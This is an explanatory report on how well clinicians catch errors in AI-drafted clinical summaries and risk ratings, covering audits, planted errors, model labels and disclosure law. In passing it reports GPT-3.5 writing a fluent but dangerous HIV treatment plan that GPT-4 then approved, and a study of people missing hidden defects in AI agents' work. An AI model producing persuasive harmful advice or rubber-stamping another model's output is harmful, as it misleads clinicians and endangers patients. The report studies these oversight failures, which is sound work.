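When reviewers catch only a third of the errors, halving the model's error rate leaves as few errors as doubling the catch rate. The table leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, which matter relatively more as models improve. If clinicians introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts, they add about 10 wrong drafts per 1,000. That is a modest addition to 33 wrong drafts, but it is more than the 7 that remain when the model errs in 1% of drafts and reviewers catch a third. Most experiments on review count only the errors that clinicians miss, so the formula's rate for introduced errors is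 largely guesswork.

### When errors become rare

Each row of the table uses the same three catch rates, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The best evidence for this comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread these over nine months, so the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, so half of the cases they saw there had cancer.

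The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were evidently visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but chance could explain that difference.

The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. Their result also gives reason to doubt that clinicians in Biro's simulation would have done much better with real patients.

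*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. If the same applies to Emily, she could still recognize a wrong dose but would be more willing to let a doubtful one pass.

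The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told that there was nothing to find come to expect nothing. Clinicians rarely get such prompt feedback on a draft, so the effect may be weaker for them. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find little.

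Research on automation also suggests that people catch fewer errors when a system seems reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working manually. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive.

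Checking a draft against a record is a different task from scanning an image, and few if any studies seem to have varied the error rate in clinical drafts to see how the catch rate changes. If reviewers of drafts also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a better model will usually still reduce harm, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces errors. At the miss rates Evans found, 1,000 mammograms with 500 cancers would lead to 60 misses, and 1,000 with 10 cancers would lead to 3, so a 50-fold drop in cancers would reduce misses only 20-fold.

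Where review had been working well, a more accurate model could lead to more errors getting through. Suppose that 5% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of them, so that 5 wrong drafts per 1,000 get through. If a new model errs in only 1% of drafts but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the wrong ones, 6 per 1,000 get through. This cannot happen where reviewers caught only a third of the original errors, because about 33 wrong drafts per 1,000 were getting through and the new model produces only 10.

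### When the clinician and the model fail on the same cases

The catch rate also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. A clinician has a good chance of noticing errors if they are mostly on easy cases, but her review will add little if the model fails on the cases she would get wrong herself.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool. Evaluators would record a clinician's diagnosis and plan before she sees the model's output, then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against an agreed standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are:

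| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In the example's 1,000 cases, the clinician working alone is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about 7. Both are actually wrong in 15 (1.5%), so the clinician is wrong on 20% of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, about twice her usual rate. A hospital that assumed independence would expect her to be right on 68 of those 75 cases, but she is right on 60.

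The AI and the clinician reviewing it are likely to make some of the same errors, because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program were each given a million tests. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Amoei and colleagues also cite evidence that cancers radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are hard for AI too.

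The same table shows the best and worst results the clinician could get with the model. If she chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, 15 cases would still be wrong, and if she always chose the wrong one when they disagreed, 155 would be. She gets 95 wrong alone, so adding the model could prevent up to 80 errors or add up to 60, depending on how she handles the 140 cases in which only one of them is right. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to an independent second clinician, which in this example means at least 14% of all cases.

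One proposal is to reject a tool if the number of shared errors exceeds a limit set in advance, such as 1.2 times the number expected if the clinician's and model's errors were independent. This test needs a very large sample. At the error rates in the example, a clinician and model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit of 1,000 cases would also include only about ten instances of a harm that occurs in about 1% of cases.

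The ratio can also mislead. If a model is wrong in only 2% of cases, and the clinician also gets all of those wrong, the overlap is more than ten times the 0.19% that independence would predict, and the tool fails badly on this measure. But a clinician who simply adopted the model's answers would cut her errors from 95 per 1,000 to 20. The high ratio usefully shows that her review cannot improve the model, but it does not make the model dangerous. Amoei and colleagues set a separate requirement for accuracy, and they want a stricter limit for cases with serious harm.

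Amoei and colleagues describe the framework as conceptual and know of no hospital that has published the audit's four counts for its own clinicians and cases. They also want evaluators to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because a clinician's answers when working alone cannot show whether she would abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

### Planting errors

A hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in the ordinary flow of work and counting how many its staff correct. Evans and colleagues planted test cases among radiologists' ordinary work, and suggest that their method could become part of a routine quality audit. They gave each test case a fictitious name, number and history, and blocked it from any official report. They told a radiologist that a case was a test only when she tried to file an abnormal result. A clinic could do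 much the same with messages from invented patients, each with a flawed draft reply that the software holds back after the clinician presses send. A flawed summary is harder to plant, because it needs a whole invented record and a clinician may notice that the patient isn't hers.

Airports have long used this kind of test. Their software projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards that the threat was not real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), reports that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. But *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognize some of the images as artificial, and that some images show weapons in places where no terrorist would put them. If clinicians spotted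 planted drafts in this way, the measured catch rate would overstate how often they catch real errors.

Planting errors can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls. When they scattered extra trials, each with a T, through the task, the students found more of the real targets. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A clinic that planted only wrong doses might therefore improve its staff's attention to doses but learn nothing about how well they notice missing findings. The benefit may not exceed that of other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

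Measuring the catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If staff catch 17 of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 48%. If they catch 67 of 200, it narrows to between 27% and 40%. To keep planted errors to 1% of drafts, so that staff don't become unusually alert, the hospital would have to spread those 200 over 20,000 drafts. It could measure a department's catch rate this way, but not an individual's. In the Boston study, each radiologist saw only about eight test cases on average, too few to judge one person's performance.

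### Re-reading what clinicians accepted

Experts can instead take a random sample of outputs that clinicians have already accepted and compare them with the source. This directly measures residual error, including naturally occurring mistakes and errors that reviewers introduced. The sample must be large, because if 3.3% of accepted drafts contain an error, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that a sample of 50 will contain none.

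If the experts also read the original drafts, they can work out the catch rate. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* did this for 217 notes produced by speech recognition software. The error rate was 7.4% in the software's version, 0.4% after professional transcriptionists had edited it and 0.3% after physicians had signed it. The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors. The physicians seem to have removed perhaps a quarter of the rest, though that share is very uncertain because the figures are small and rounded. Their lower catch rate would fit the evidence on rare errors, since the notes they received contained few errors, but the remaining errors may also have been the hardest to see.

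*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* provides a smaller example. An audit of 50 LLM drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each used that draft to write a note, and all but the least experienced removed the false statement. For the six cases with omissions, 21 of the 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand left out the same item, so some of the omissions may have been reasonable choices.

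Experts need to apply the same fixed standard for what counts as an error to both drafts and accepted versions. *One note in three* reports that AI models upheld 9.3% of 1,295 suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% of the same suspected errors under a lenient one. If a hospital applied the lenient standard to 1,000 suspected errors in its drafts and the strict one to the signed notes, it would count 790 errors before review and 93 after. It would then report a catch rate of 88% even if nobody had corrected anything.

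Re-reading takes a lot of expert time, so hospitals will want to use models for it, but models are weakest at finding omissions. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation and check each one against the note, the most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. This method works better than asking a model whether anything is missing, but it would still miss most of the incomplete notes.

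A hospital that uses both methods can check one against the other. If 5% of drafts are wrong and staff catch a third of the planted errors, experts who re-read the accepted drafts should find errors in at least 3.3% of them. If they find errors in only 1%, the planted errors were probably harder to catch than natural ones, or the experts are missing errors too.

### Logs and later outcomes

Software can record whether a clinician opened the source behind a statement and how long she spent on the page. These logs are easy to collect and cover every output, but they record only what she did on the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more without typing, but others missed defects even though they appeared to be working hard. It is a little more informative when a clinician signs a summary without opening any source, because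 she probably hasn't checked it unless she had already read the chart.

Logs are more useful when combined with planted errors. If the clinicians who missed a wrong dose never opened the note it came from, the hospital should look at their workload or the design of the links. If they opened the note and still accepted the dose, more links won't help.

For risk ratings, a hospital eventually has to compare the final decisions with patients' outcomes. It can then calculate sensitivity and predictive value before and after review, and see whether clinicians improved on the model when they overruled it. The comparison is slow, and treatment can prevent the event that the rating predicted.

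Outcomes are a poor measure of errors in summaries. Most wrong statements do no harm, and any harm that occurs may have other causes. The woman whose summary left out the lung nodule might be diagnosed with cancer two years later at another hospital, and nobody might connect the diagnosis to the omission. But outcomes can reveal an error that every other method would miss, such as a drug name that the software transcribed wrongly, so that the record contains the same mistake.

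### Why edit rates and satisfaction are poor substitutes

Hospitals already have figures, often from the supplier, on how much clinicians edit AI drafts. At UC Davis, where the physicians all used the same AI scribe, the average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Differences in the quality of the drafts could not plausibly explain that range.

The amount of editing did not match the physicians' own reports of errors either. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, although all 26 notes they assessed got perfect scores. Family physicians changed 8.3%, but some of their notes scored below 2 out of 4. The specialists' editing figure covers only 21 notes, but it suggests that much of the rewriting was a matter of preference.

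An unedited draft is equally hard to interpret. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes untouched, but they reported no problems in 68% of those they assessed, so many untouched notes may have needed no changes. The UC Davis team plans to watch for trends in heavily edited and unedited notes as an early sign that vigilance is changing. This is sensible because the figures are easy to collect, as long as someone then reads the notes.

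The trust that Biro's physicians placed in their drafts shows that satisfaction is no better as a measure. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often expressed high confidence after missing a defect, and their confidence did not adjust after they saw the results of the previous round. Telling clinicians their scores may therefore not be enough to make their self-assessments reliable.

### The evaluation at Guy's and St Thomas'

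*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, August 2026) reports an evaluation at Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS hospital trust in London, that combined staff ratings with a model acting as judge. All five authors work for Careology, whose app lets people with cancer record information such as symptoms, medications, temperature and mood between appointments. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, summarized these entries for the clinical team.

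Nineteen staff, including specialist nurses, physiotherapists and oncology clinicians, read summaries, reviewed the patients' data and gave ratings from 1 to 5. More than three-quarters of the ratings for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the data were 4 or 5, and none was 1 or 2. The separate rating for overall quality fell to 2 where a rater reported a dosing error. The team traced this to medication information that the rater expected but the model had never received. A better model would not have fixed this problem or prevented the complaints about outdated data, which arose because the summary did not make clear what period it covered.

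The team also used Mistral, a model from another company, to score 103 summaries. The average scores were 0.94 out of 1 for faithfulness and 0.86 for completeness, and some summaries scored 0 on each measure. People who inspected the summaries with low completeness scores found that the main fault was omitting the patient's name after the first sentence. The prompt had asked for the name in every sentence, so a breach of style had lowered a score that readers could mistake for a measure of clinical completeness.

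Some of the 23 summaries with imperfect faithfulness scores had more serious faults. One gave the wrong weight, and another described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it. But the judge also marked down a summary for giving an assessment's date as November 21st instead of November 21st, 2025, as it appeared in the data. Based on the explanation printed in the paper, this was not an error. A hospital that relied on the scores without reading the summaries would have misjudged how many were faulty and what was wrong with them.

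The staff and the model used partly different criteria, so Ahmad and colleagues could not compare the two sets of scores directly. The high completeness scores are weak evidence that little was missing, because LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions.

The evaluation gives evidence of how often the summaries are wrong, but not of how often clinicians would notice, because the raters were told to compare each summary with the data and the team planted no errors. Careology has since attached the source data to every summary and planned a second round of testing with clinical staff. If the team added errors to a few summaries before that round, it could also measure how often the staff catch them.

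## What providers should be told about the model's output

Once a hospital knows how often its tool is wrong and how often its staff notice, it has to decide which of those facts to tell the staff, and when. Yang and colleagues want providers to know the potential risks of LLM results, but they don't specify what to tell them. One way to choose is to ask what Emily would do differently if she knew a given fact. If she knows that summaries often leave things out, she can read the log before relying on one. Knowing who funded the model would probably not change what she does, so the hospital can leave that out.

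### Labels for clinicians and cards for buyers

The best-known label for clinical models came from a question about misuse. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, describe a team whose model predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The team meant it to prompt early discussion of palliative care and the goals of treatment, but someone asked whether it could also triage patients for intensive care.

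Using the model's ratings to triage patients would have been dangerous, because the model had learned from patients who received treatment. If intensive care usually saves a certain kind of patient, the model will rate that patient as low risk, and the hospital might then withhold the care that kept the risk low. Sendak and colleagues compare this with a 2015 pneumonia model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had been giving them intensive care.

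*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet for a mortality model, with a warning not to use the model to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit their care. A clinician can follow that instruction without knowing how the model works.

Sendak and colleagues developed the idea into the Model Facts label, a single page based on product information for food, drugs and devices. Their example, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians to use the model only in settings where it has been evaluated, not to use it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere has to produce a new label with its own performance figures.

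The updated template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has fields for monitoring and updates, and one headed "Discontinue use if". Its performance table has separate rows for local tests on past patients, local tests on new patients, and tests elsewhere. One column gives the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 60%, which helps a buyer compare two models. But a nurse needs the figures at the threshold her own clinic uses, which may differ. The table also still has a column for the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, although Sendak and colleagues wrote that it gives no actionable guidance to a clinician who receives an alert.

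The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose supporters include hospitals and software companies, has a longer format, the Applied Model Card, which it designed mainly for procurement and hospitals' internal governance (CHAI, 2024). The card covers generative models and has a field for the version of any foundation model inside the product, such as Claude 3. Other fields cover reimbursement status, security accreditations and the people consulted during design. A purchasing committee may want these details, but they won't help Emily with John's message. CHAI still labels the card a draft on its web page, though there is now a public registry of completed cards.

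Neither format quite fits a dashboard like Talk2Care's. Duke's template suits the risk dot but has no place to report omissions or fabrications in a summary. CHAI lets suppliers choose their own measures of safety and reliability, so a supplier could complete the card without counting errors by type.

Sendak and colleagues offered their Model Facts label as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing, and there is little evidence that either format changes what clinicians do. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues showed three formats to eight clinicians and eight AI experts for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026). The participants liked the first page of Model Facts best, but wanted it to include the size of the training data and the criteria for including patients. They also found the sections on limitations often too vague.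 The paper cites an earlier study in which readers did not understand the label's performance table.

These are opinions from a small group of volunteers who saw the formats in a fixed order. Five of the eight clinicians had experience with prediction models, so their preferences may not apply to generated text.

### Before use

A clinician needs some information once, before she starts using the tool. The table pairs each item with a decision.

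| Item | What the clinician can decide |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the output suits the decision she has to make |
| Excluded patients | Whether to ignore the output for this patient |
| Source data | Where else she needs to look |
| Model version | Whether the label's figures apply to the output on her screen |
| Local error rates by type | What to check first, and whether to read the record for omissions |
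| Catch rate in testing | Whether to rely on a summary because a colleague has signed it |
| Known weak groups | Which patients' outputs to check in full |

Misunderstanding a tool's purpose can harm patients even if the model is accurate. Mingels and colleagues describe a breast cancer tool called INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk of recurrence in patients who have finished curative treatment. People instead used it to guide the choice of first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. A statement of a tool's purpose should therefore name the most likely misuse. For Talk2Care's dashboard, that would probably be closing a low-rated message without reading it.

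Error rates are useful only when the label separates them by type, because the type determines how a provider should check a summary. Suppose a tool makes errors in 20% of its summaries. If the errors are mostly fabrications, the provider should check the summary's statements against their sources. If they are mostly omissions, the provider should read the log instead, because checking the statements won't reveal what was left out.

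Providers should also be told which version of the model these error rates describe. The early NYU Langone tool often put events in the wrong order, so a warning to check the sequence would have helped its users. With a newer model, the same warning could send clinicians looking for an error that has become rare.

The clinicians in the Dutch interviews wanted to know about the training data so that they could judge whether a model suited a particular patient. That makes sense for a fitted score. For a prompted LLM, Emily needs to know which patients the clinic tested it on, because nobody can give her a list of the patients it learned from and the size of its training text would not help her.

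William Small, who led the NYU study, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that users should know that AI makes errors, which types it makes, and that it "can convince clinicians" its output is correct. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5, which wrote a fluent, well-organized plan for treating a patient with HIV and a fungal form of meningitis. Two of the plan's recommendations could have seriously harmed the patient. The researchers gave the plan to GPT-4, which approved it.

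Clinicians who know about automation bias still need to know how to counter it, since even the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial did worse with flawed advice. The warning would probably work better as an instruction, such as "compare every dose with the latest note, however well the summary reads". NYU Langone also changed the screen to link each fact to its source note. Small names education and real-time decision support as priorities as the hospital expands the tool's use.

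### With each output

Other information changes from one output to the next and belongs beside the text.

Clinicians should be told when a model wrote a summary, because this affects how they treat a statement they cannot find in the record. A colleague may have learned the fact at the bedside, and the clinician can phone to ask. A model cannot have learned it that way, so the clinician should remove the statement or confirm it with the patient. The notice that a model wrote the summary has to stay with the text after the clinician signs it, or the next reader will assume the clinician wrote it. Sendak and colleagues leave open how to inform someone who receives only a text notification and may not realize that it came from a model.

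A physician also needs to know which records the model read, and when. According to the medical reference service epocrates, MedAgentBrief, the Stanford discharge tool, omitted information for three reasons. Some events happened after the tool wrote its overnight draft, some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the clinical notes, and the model failed to recognize other details as important. A notice could address the first two causes by giving the time of the draft and listing the results and notes the draft did not cover. The physician could then open those few items without rereading the record. To find details the model failed to recognize as important, she would have to read the same records it did.

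A summarization tool can exclude notes that clinicians would expect it to use. The tool in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* first summarized eligible notes longer than 500 characters. Every note in the invented pneumonia record is shorter than that, including the one that lowers the warfarin dose. Most real notes are longer, but a clinician who knew about the cutoff would have good reason to read the short ones.

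If an automatic checker finds a statement that the record does not support, the screen should mark that statement, so that Emily can look it up first. The checker needs to be very accurate, however. Suppose a summary has 15 true statements, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of true statements. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.95^15 = 54%

More than half of the entirely correct summaries would carry a warning, and Emily would soon learn to ignore the warnings. At a false-flag rate of 1%, 14% of the entirely correct summaries would carry one.

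A confidence cue could let a clinician spend less time on outputs that are likely to be right, but only if the clinic has checked the cue against actual results. If 95% of the summaries marked "high confidence" are correct and 70% of the others are, she can reasonably spend more of her time checking the others. CHAI's card lists confidence indicators among the features that make a system more transparent, but an untested indicator could mislead her more than having none, so the clinic should leave the cue off the screen if nobody has measured how well it works.

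### After a change or an incident

When the supplier changes the model, clinicians need to know which of their habits to change, and they can't learn that from a version number alone. For example, if they are told that the new version reads the medication list, they can stop looking up every drug themselves once the clinic has tested the change.

After a fault, providers most urgently need to know which past outputs it affected. If the model listed old doses as current for a week, someone has to find those summaries and contact the patients. Duke's template and CHAI's card describe a product rather than its individual outputs, so they have no field for this. The hospital would have to store the model version, the time, and the name of the signing clinician with every summary. It could then send each clinician a list of their affected patients.

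A hospital needs to keep its old labels, because an investigator may later have to establish what a nurse knew when she signed a summary. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, propose a model card that its publisher can withdraw but not silently rewrite, with each new version linked to the one it replaces. They keep the history on a blockchain so that anyone can verify it, though a hospital probably doesn't need a blockchain for its own staff.

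Clinicians also need an easy way to report a fault. CHAI puts a contact for reporting problems near the top of its card. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how users of Sepsis Watch, Duke's sepsis tool, could send written comments through the application. A committee of administrators, physicians and nurses monitored the program. A button on the dashboard would suit Emily better than a supplier's email address, since the software could attach the summary and its version number. She should also know when she may stop using the tool without asking anyone, and Duke's "Discontinue use if" field could hold that rule.

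### A specimen warning

The following specimen is for a dashboard like Talk2Care's. All its figures, dates and versions are invented. Emily would read the first part before she used the dashboard:

> This dashboard is for choosing which messages to open first and preparing follow-up calls. Providers should not use it to change a dose or to close a message unread. The clinic has not tested it on patients under 65, conversations in languages other than English, or the first 24 hours after surgery, and providers should ignore the summary and the risk dot in these cases. The model reads the conversation and a short patient profile, but not the hospital record. Of 400 summaries that nurses checked, 60 left out something relevant, 20 misreported something and 4 included something the patient never said, so providers should read the log before they act. For patients whose first language is not English,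 9 of 60 summaries misreported something, and providers should confirm drug names with these patients by phone. The model left 3 in 10 important passages unhighlighted, so providers should not read only the highlighted ones. The risk dot rated 24 of 40 urgent messages high, 8 moderate and 8 low, so providers should open every low-rated message before the end of their shift. When nurses reviewed summaries in a test, they corrected 15 of 30 wrong statements and 9 of 30 omissions, so a colleague's signature does not mean that nothing is missing. These figures are for version 2.1, tested in May.

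The second part would appear beside John's summary:

> A model wrote this at 9:14 from this conversation. It has not read John's hospital record or the surgeon's instructions. The questions covered only pain and medication. One statement, "severe swelling," has no match in the conversation.

The third part would reach her only after a fault:

> From June 3 to June 9, version 2.2 sometimes gave a patient's old dose as the current one. You signed 14 summaries from those days that mention a dose. Open the list and check them against the logs today. The clinic has gone back to version 2.1. If you see another wrong dose, press Report.

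Many tools would have only this:

> AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

The short disclaimer is true and takes a couple of seconds to read, but it doesn't help Emily decide what to check in John's summary, and she might spend her time confirming the pain score. With the longer notice, she can search the log for swelling, find nothing and delete the statement, which the model may have copied from the worked example in its prompt. She can also see that the assistant never asked about bleeding, and phone John to ask.

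The longer notice takes longer to read. The part beside John's summary has 37 words, which take about 11 seconds at 200 words a minute. If Emily opens 60 messages in a shift, she would spend 11 minutes reading them. Most of the text would be the same each time, so after the first week the clinic could replace the repeated part with a symbol and write out only what is unusual about a message.

### Repeated warnings

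Clinicians may stop reading even a well-written notice. The clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed expected their peers to skip or forget disclaimers, and some worried that people would tire of pop-ups or ignore them. The interviewees wanted a short notice inside the software, with more detail available to anyone who looked for it.

The specimen is meant to address this by separating fixed facts from those that change. Emily reads the fixed facts once, preferably in a practice session on the day she first uses the tool, as one of the clinicians suggested. After that, she sees only what is specific to the message or has changed since.

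The AI experts interviewed thought it safest for the software to block use outside the model's scope, which would require no reading. Clinicians disagreed about this. One pointed out that some people in their 60s function like people over 80, so a doctor may have a good reason to override an age limit. Blocking seems right when no such reason exists, for example if someone opens a child's message in a tool for older adults.

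Most of the evidence here comes from people predicting what they would do. The nudge trial tested its cues on diagnoses, and few if any studies seem to have compared a layered warning with a one-line disclaimer on generated summaries. A clinic could compare them itself by planting errors in summaries for a month with the disclaimer and a month with the layered warning.

### Doubt about correct output

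A warning can also make clinicians distrust everything the model produces, which, as the earlier formula showed, wastes a useful tool.

Specific warnings should do less of this damage because they tell providers where the errors are concentrated. In the specimen, the 60 patients whose first language is not English account for 15% of the 400 summaries but 9 of the 20 misreported statements, or 45%. Emily could catch a large share of the errors by confirming drug names in her calls to those patients, and she would have no new reason to doubt the other 340 summaries. If she knows that only 1% of summaries contain a fabrication, she can reasonably trust most of what she reads and spend her time looking for omissions.

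A low published error rate may make clinicians careless. A warning about language could also lead staff to take the affected patients' messages less seriously, even though the errors are in the transcripts. Only a trial that measures how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect output could show whether the benefit of telling them about errors outweighs these risks. Such trials have so far concentrated on diagnosis.

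Saying nothing about errors may not preserve trust either. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a 2026 interview study from a European research network, warns that without clear documentation, users may refuse AI for fear of liability.

### Missing local figures

A supplier often cannot give the figures in the specimen label because it has not tested its product on the clinic's patients. A small clinic may not have the staff to test it. If the label required every figure, many tools would have no label, and some suppliers would fill the gaps with flattering figures from elsewhere.

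It would be better to state on the label that a figure is missing. Lohachab and colleagues use separate fields for claimed and validated performance. Their illustrative card, for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease, lists four figures claimed by the developer and marks the validated ones as pending. On Emily's label, the line could read "Omissions: not measured here. Read the whole log." She can act on that as easily as on a percentage. Sendak and colleagues also expected hospitals to fill in some sections of their label over time.

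A small local check is worth doing, as long as the label includes the sample size. If nurses compare 50 summaries with the logs and find no fabrications, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. A check of this size is too imprecise to rank two products, but it would probably reveal a tool that fabricates something in one out of five summaries.

Clinics that use the same version could also pool their checks. Pooling should work reasonably well for fabrications, which depend mainly on the model and its prompt. It is less safe for risk ratings, since the same sepsis score meant different things at Michigan and Emory.

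Suppliers need clinicians' help to write the warnings. AI experts told Mingels and colleagues that developers without a clinical background struggle to judge which limitations matter. A nurse who has used the dashboard for a month may also know better than the supplier which misuse is most tempting.

### Blame without time

The most serious objection to warning clinicians about the model's errors is that the warning protects the hospital by shifting blame to them. Schwartz and colleagues cite legal scholars who concluded that physicians can likely be held liable for harm if they follow AI recommendations that depart from the standard of care. If a clinician signs a warning that describes an error and later misses that error, the hospital can use the signature to show that the clinician was warned.

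For example, the specimen requires her to read the log before she acts and to open every low-rated message. If each message takes two minutes, 60 messages take two hours. If her schedule allows one hour, the clinic has made her responsible for work she has no time to do.

Keeping the error rates from Emily would not solve this, since she would still be responsible for her decisions but know less about the risks. It would be fairer to make the warning bind the clinic as well. Beside each instruction, the label could state how much time the clinic allows for it and what Emily should leave undone if that time runs out. If the clinic cannot spare two minutes per message, it should either withdraw the instruction and accept the risk itself, or limit the tool to a use that needs less checking.

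Printing the catch rate also makes it harder to put all the blame on the nurse. In the specimen label, 15% of summaries omit something relevant, and nurses correct 30% of planted omissions. If real omissions are as hard to find, about one summary in ten will still lack something relevant after review. A manager who has published those figures cannot credibly claim that a careful nurse would have caught everything. Some hospitals may prefer not to publish them for that reason. It is also unclear whether any hospital has used a label to promise nurses time for checking.

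## What the law requires of disclosure and review

A clinic can count the omissions in its own summaries, but only the developer knows how the model was built and which patients it was tested on. In the United States, a federal rule requiring developers to disclose such facts ends on December 28, 2026. Separate laws require hospitals or clinicians to tell patients about AI. A hospital could obey all of these patient-disclosure laws and still tell Emily nothing about the tool's errors, so the table shows who receives the information under each law.

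| Law | Who must act | Who is informed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified record software | Clinicians and other users | Until December 28, 2026 |
| US guidance on decision support | Developers who want to avoid device regulation | Clinicians | Since January 2026, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Hospitals | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
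| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Hospitals using certain high-risk systems | Patients | From December 2027 |
| California AB 3030 | Health facilities and practices | Patients, unless a licensed professional reviewed the message | Since January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | Patients | Since September 2025 |

### The federal label and its removal

US hospitals and physicians must use certified health record software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification requirements. In January 2024 it published a rule, HTI-1, that added requirements for predictive tools.

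From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to show its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, and how well it performs. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tool.

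The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include much of Talk2Care's dashboard. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes it as covering technology that learns from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A risk dot is clearly a prediction or a classification, and a summary might count as analysis. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says LLMs would probably qualify when a certified developer supplies them to support decisions.

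ONC's *Decision support* explains that the duty covered only tools supplied as part of the certified product. According to Crowell & Moring's analysis, it did not cover another company's tool, even if clinicians saw that tool's output through the certified software. The duty therefore probably covered Epic's own chart summary but not Duke's home-built Scout.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would drop the source attributes. ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal as a whole, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), and the American Hospital Association asked the agency to leave the decision support requirements unchanged. ONC then scaled back the rule, removing 14 of the program's 60 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*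 (2026) reports that the final rule still removes the source attributes, users' access to them, and the risk management requirements.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

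Low use at the bedside is weak evidence that the labels were useless. A purchasing committee may read a label once, before the hospital buys the tool, and every clinician there benefits without opening it. Some commenters made this point, and a large majority opposed removing the labels. Still, the attributes that Nonalgorithmic lists do not include the rate at which clinicians miss the tool's errors. Emily loses little information from the removal, but the people who decide whether she gets the tool lose more.

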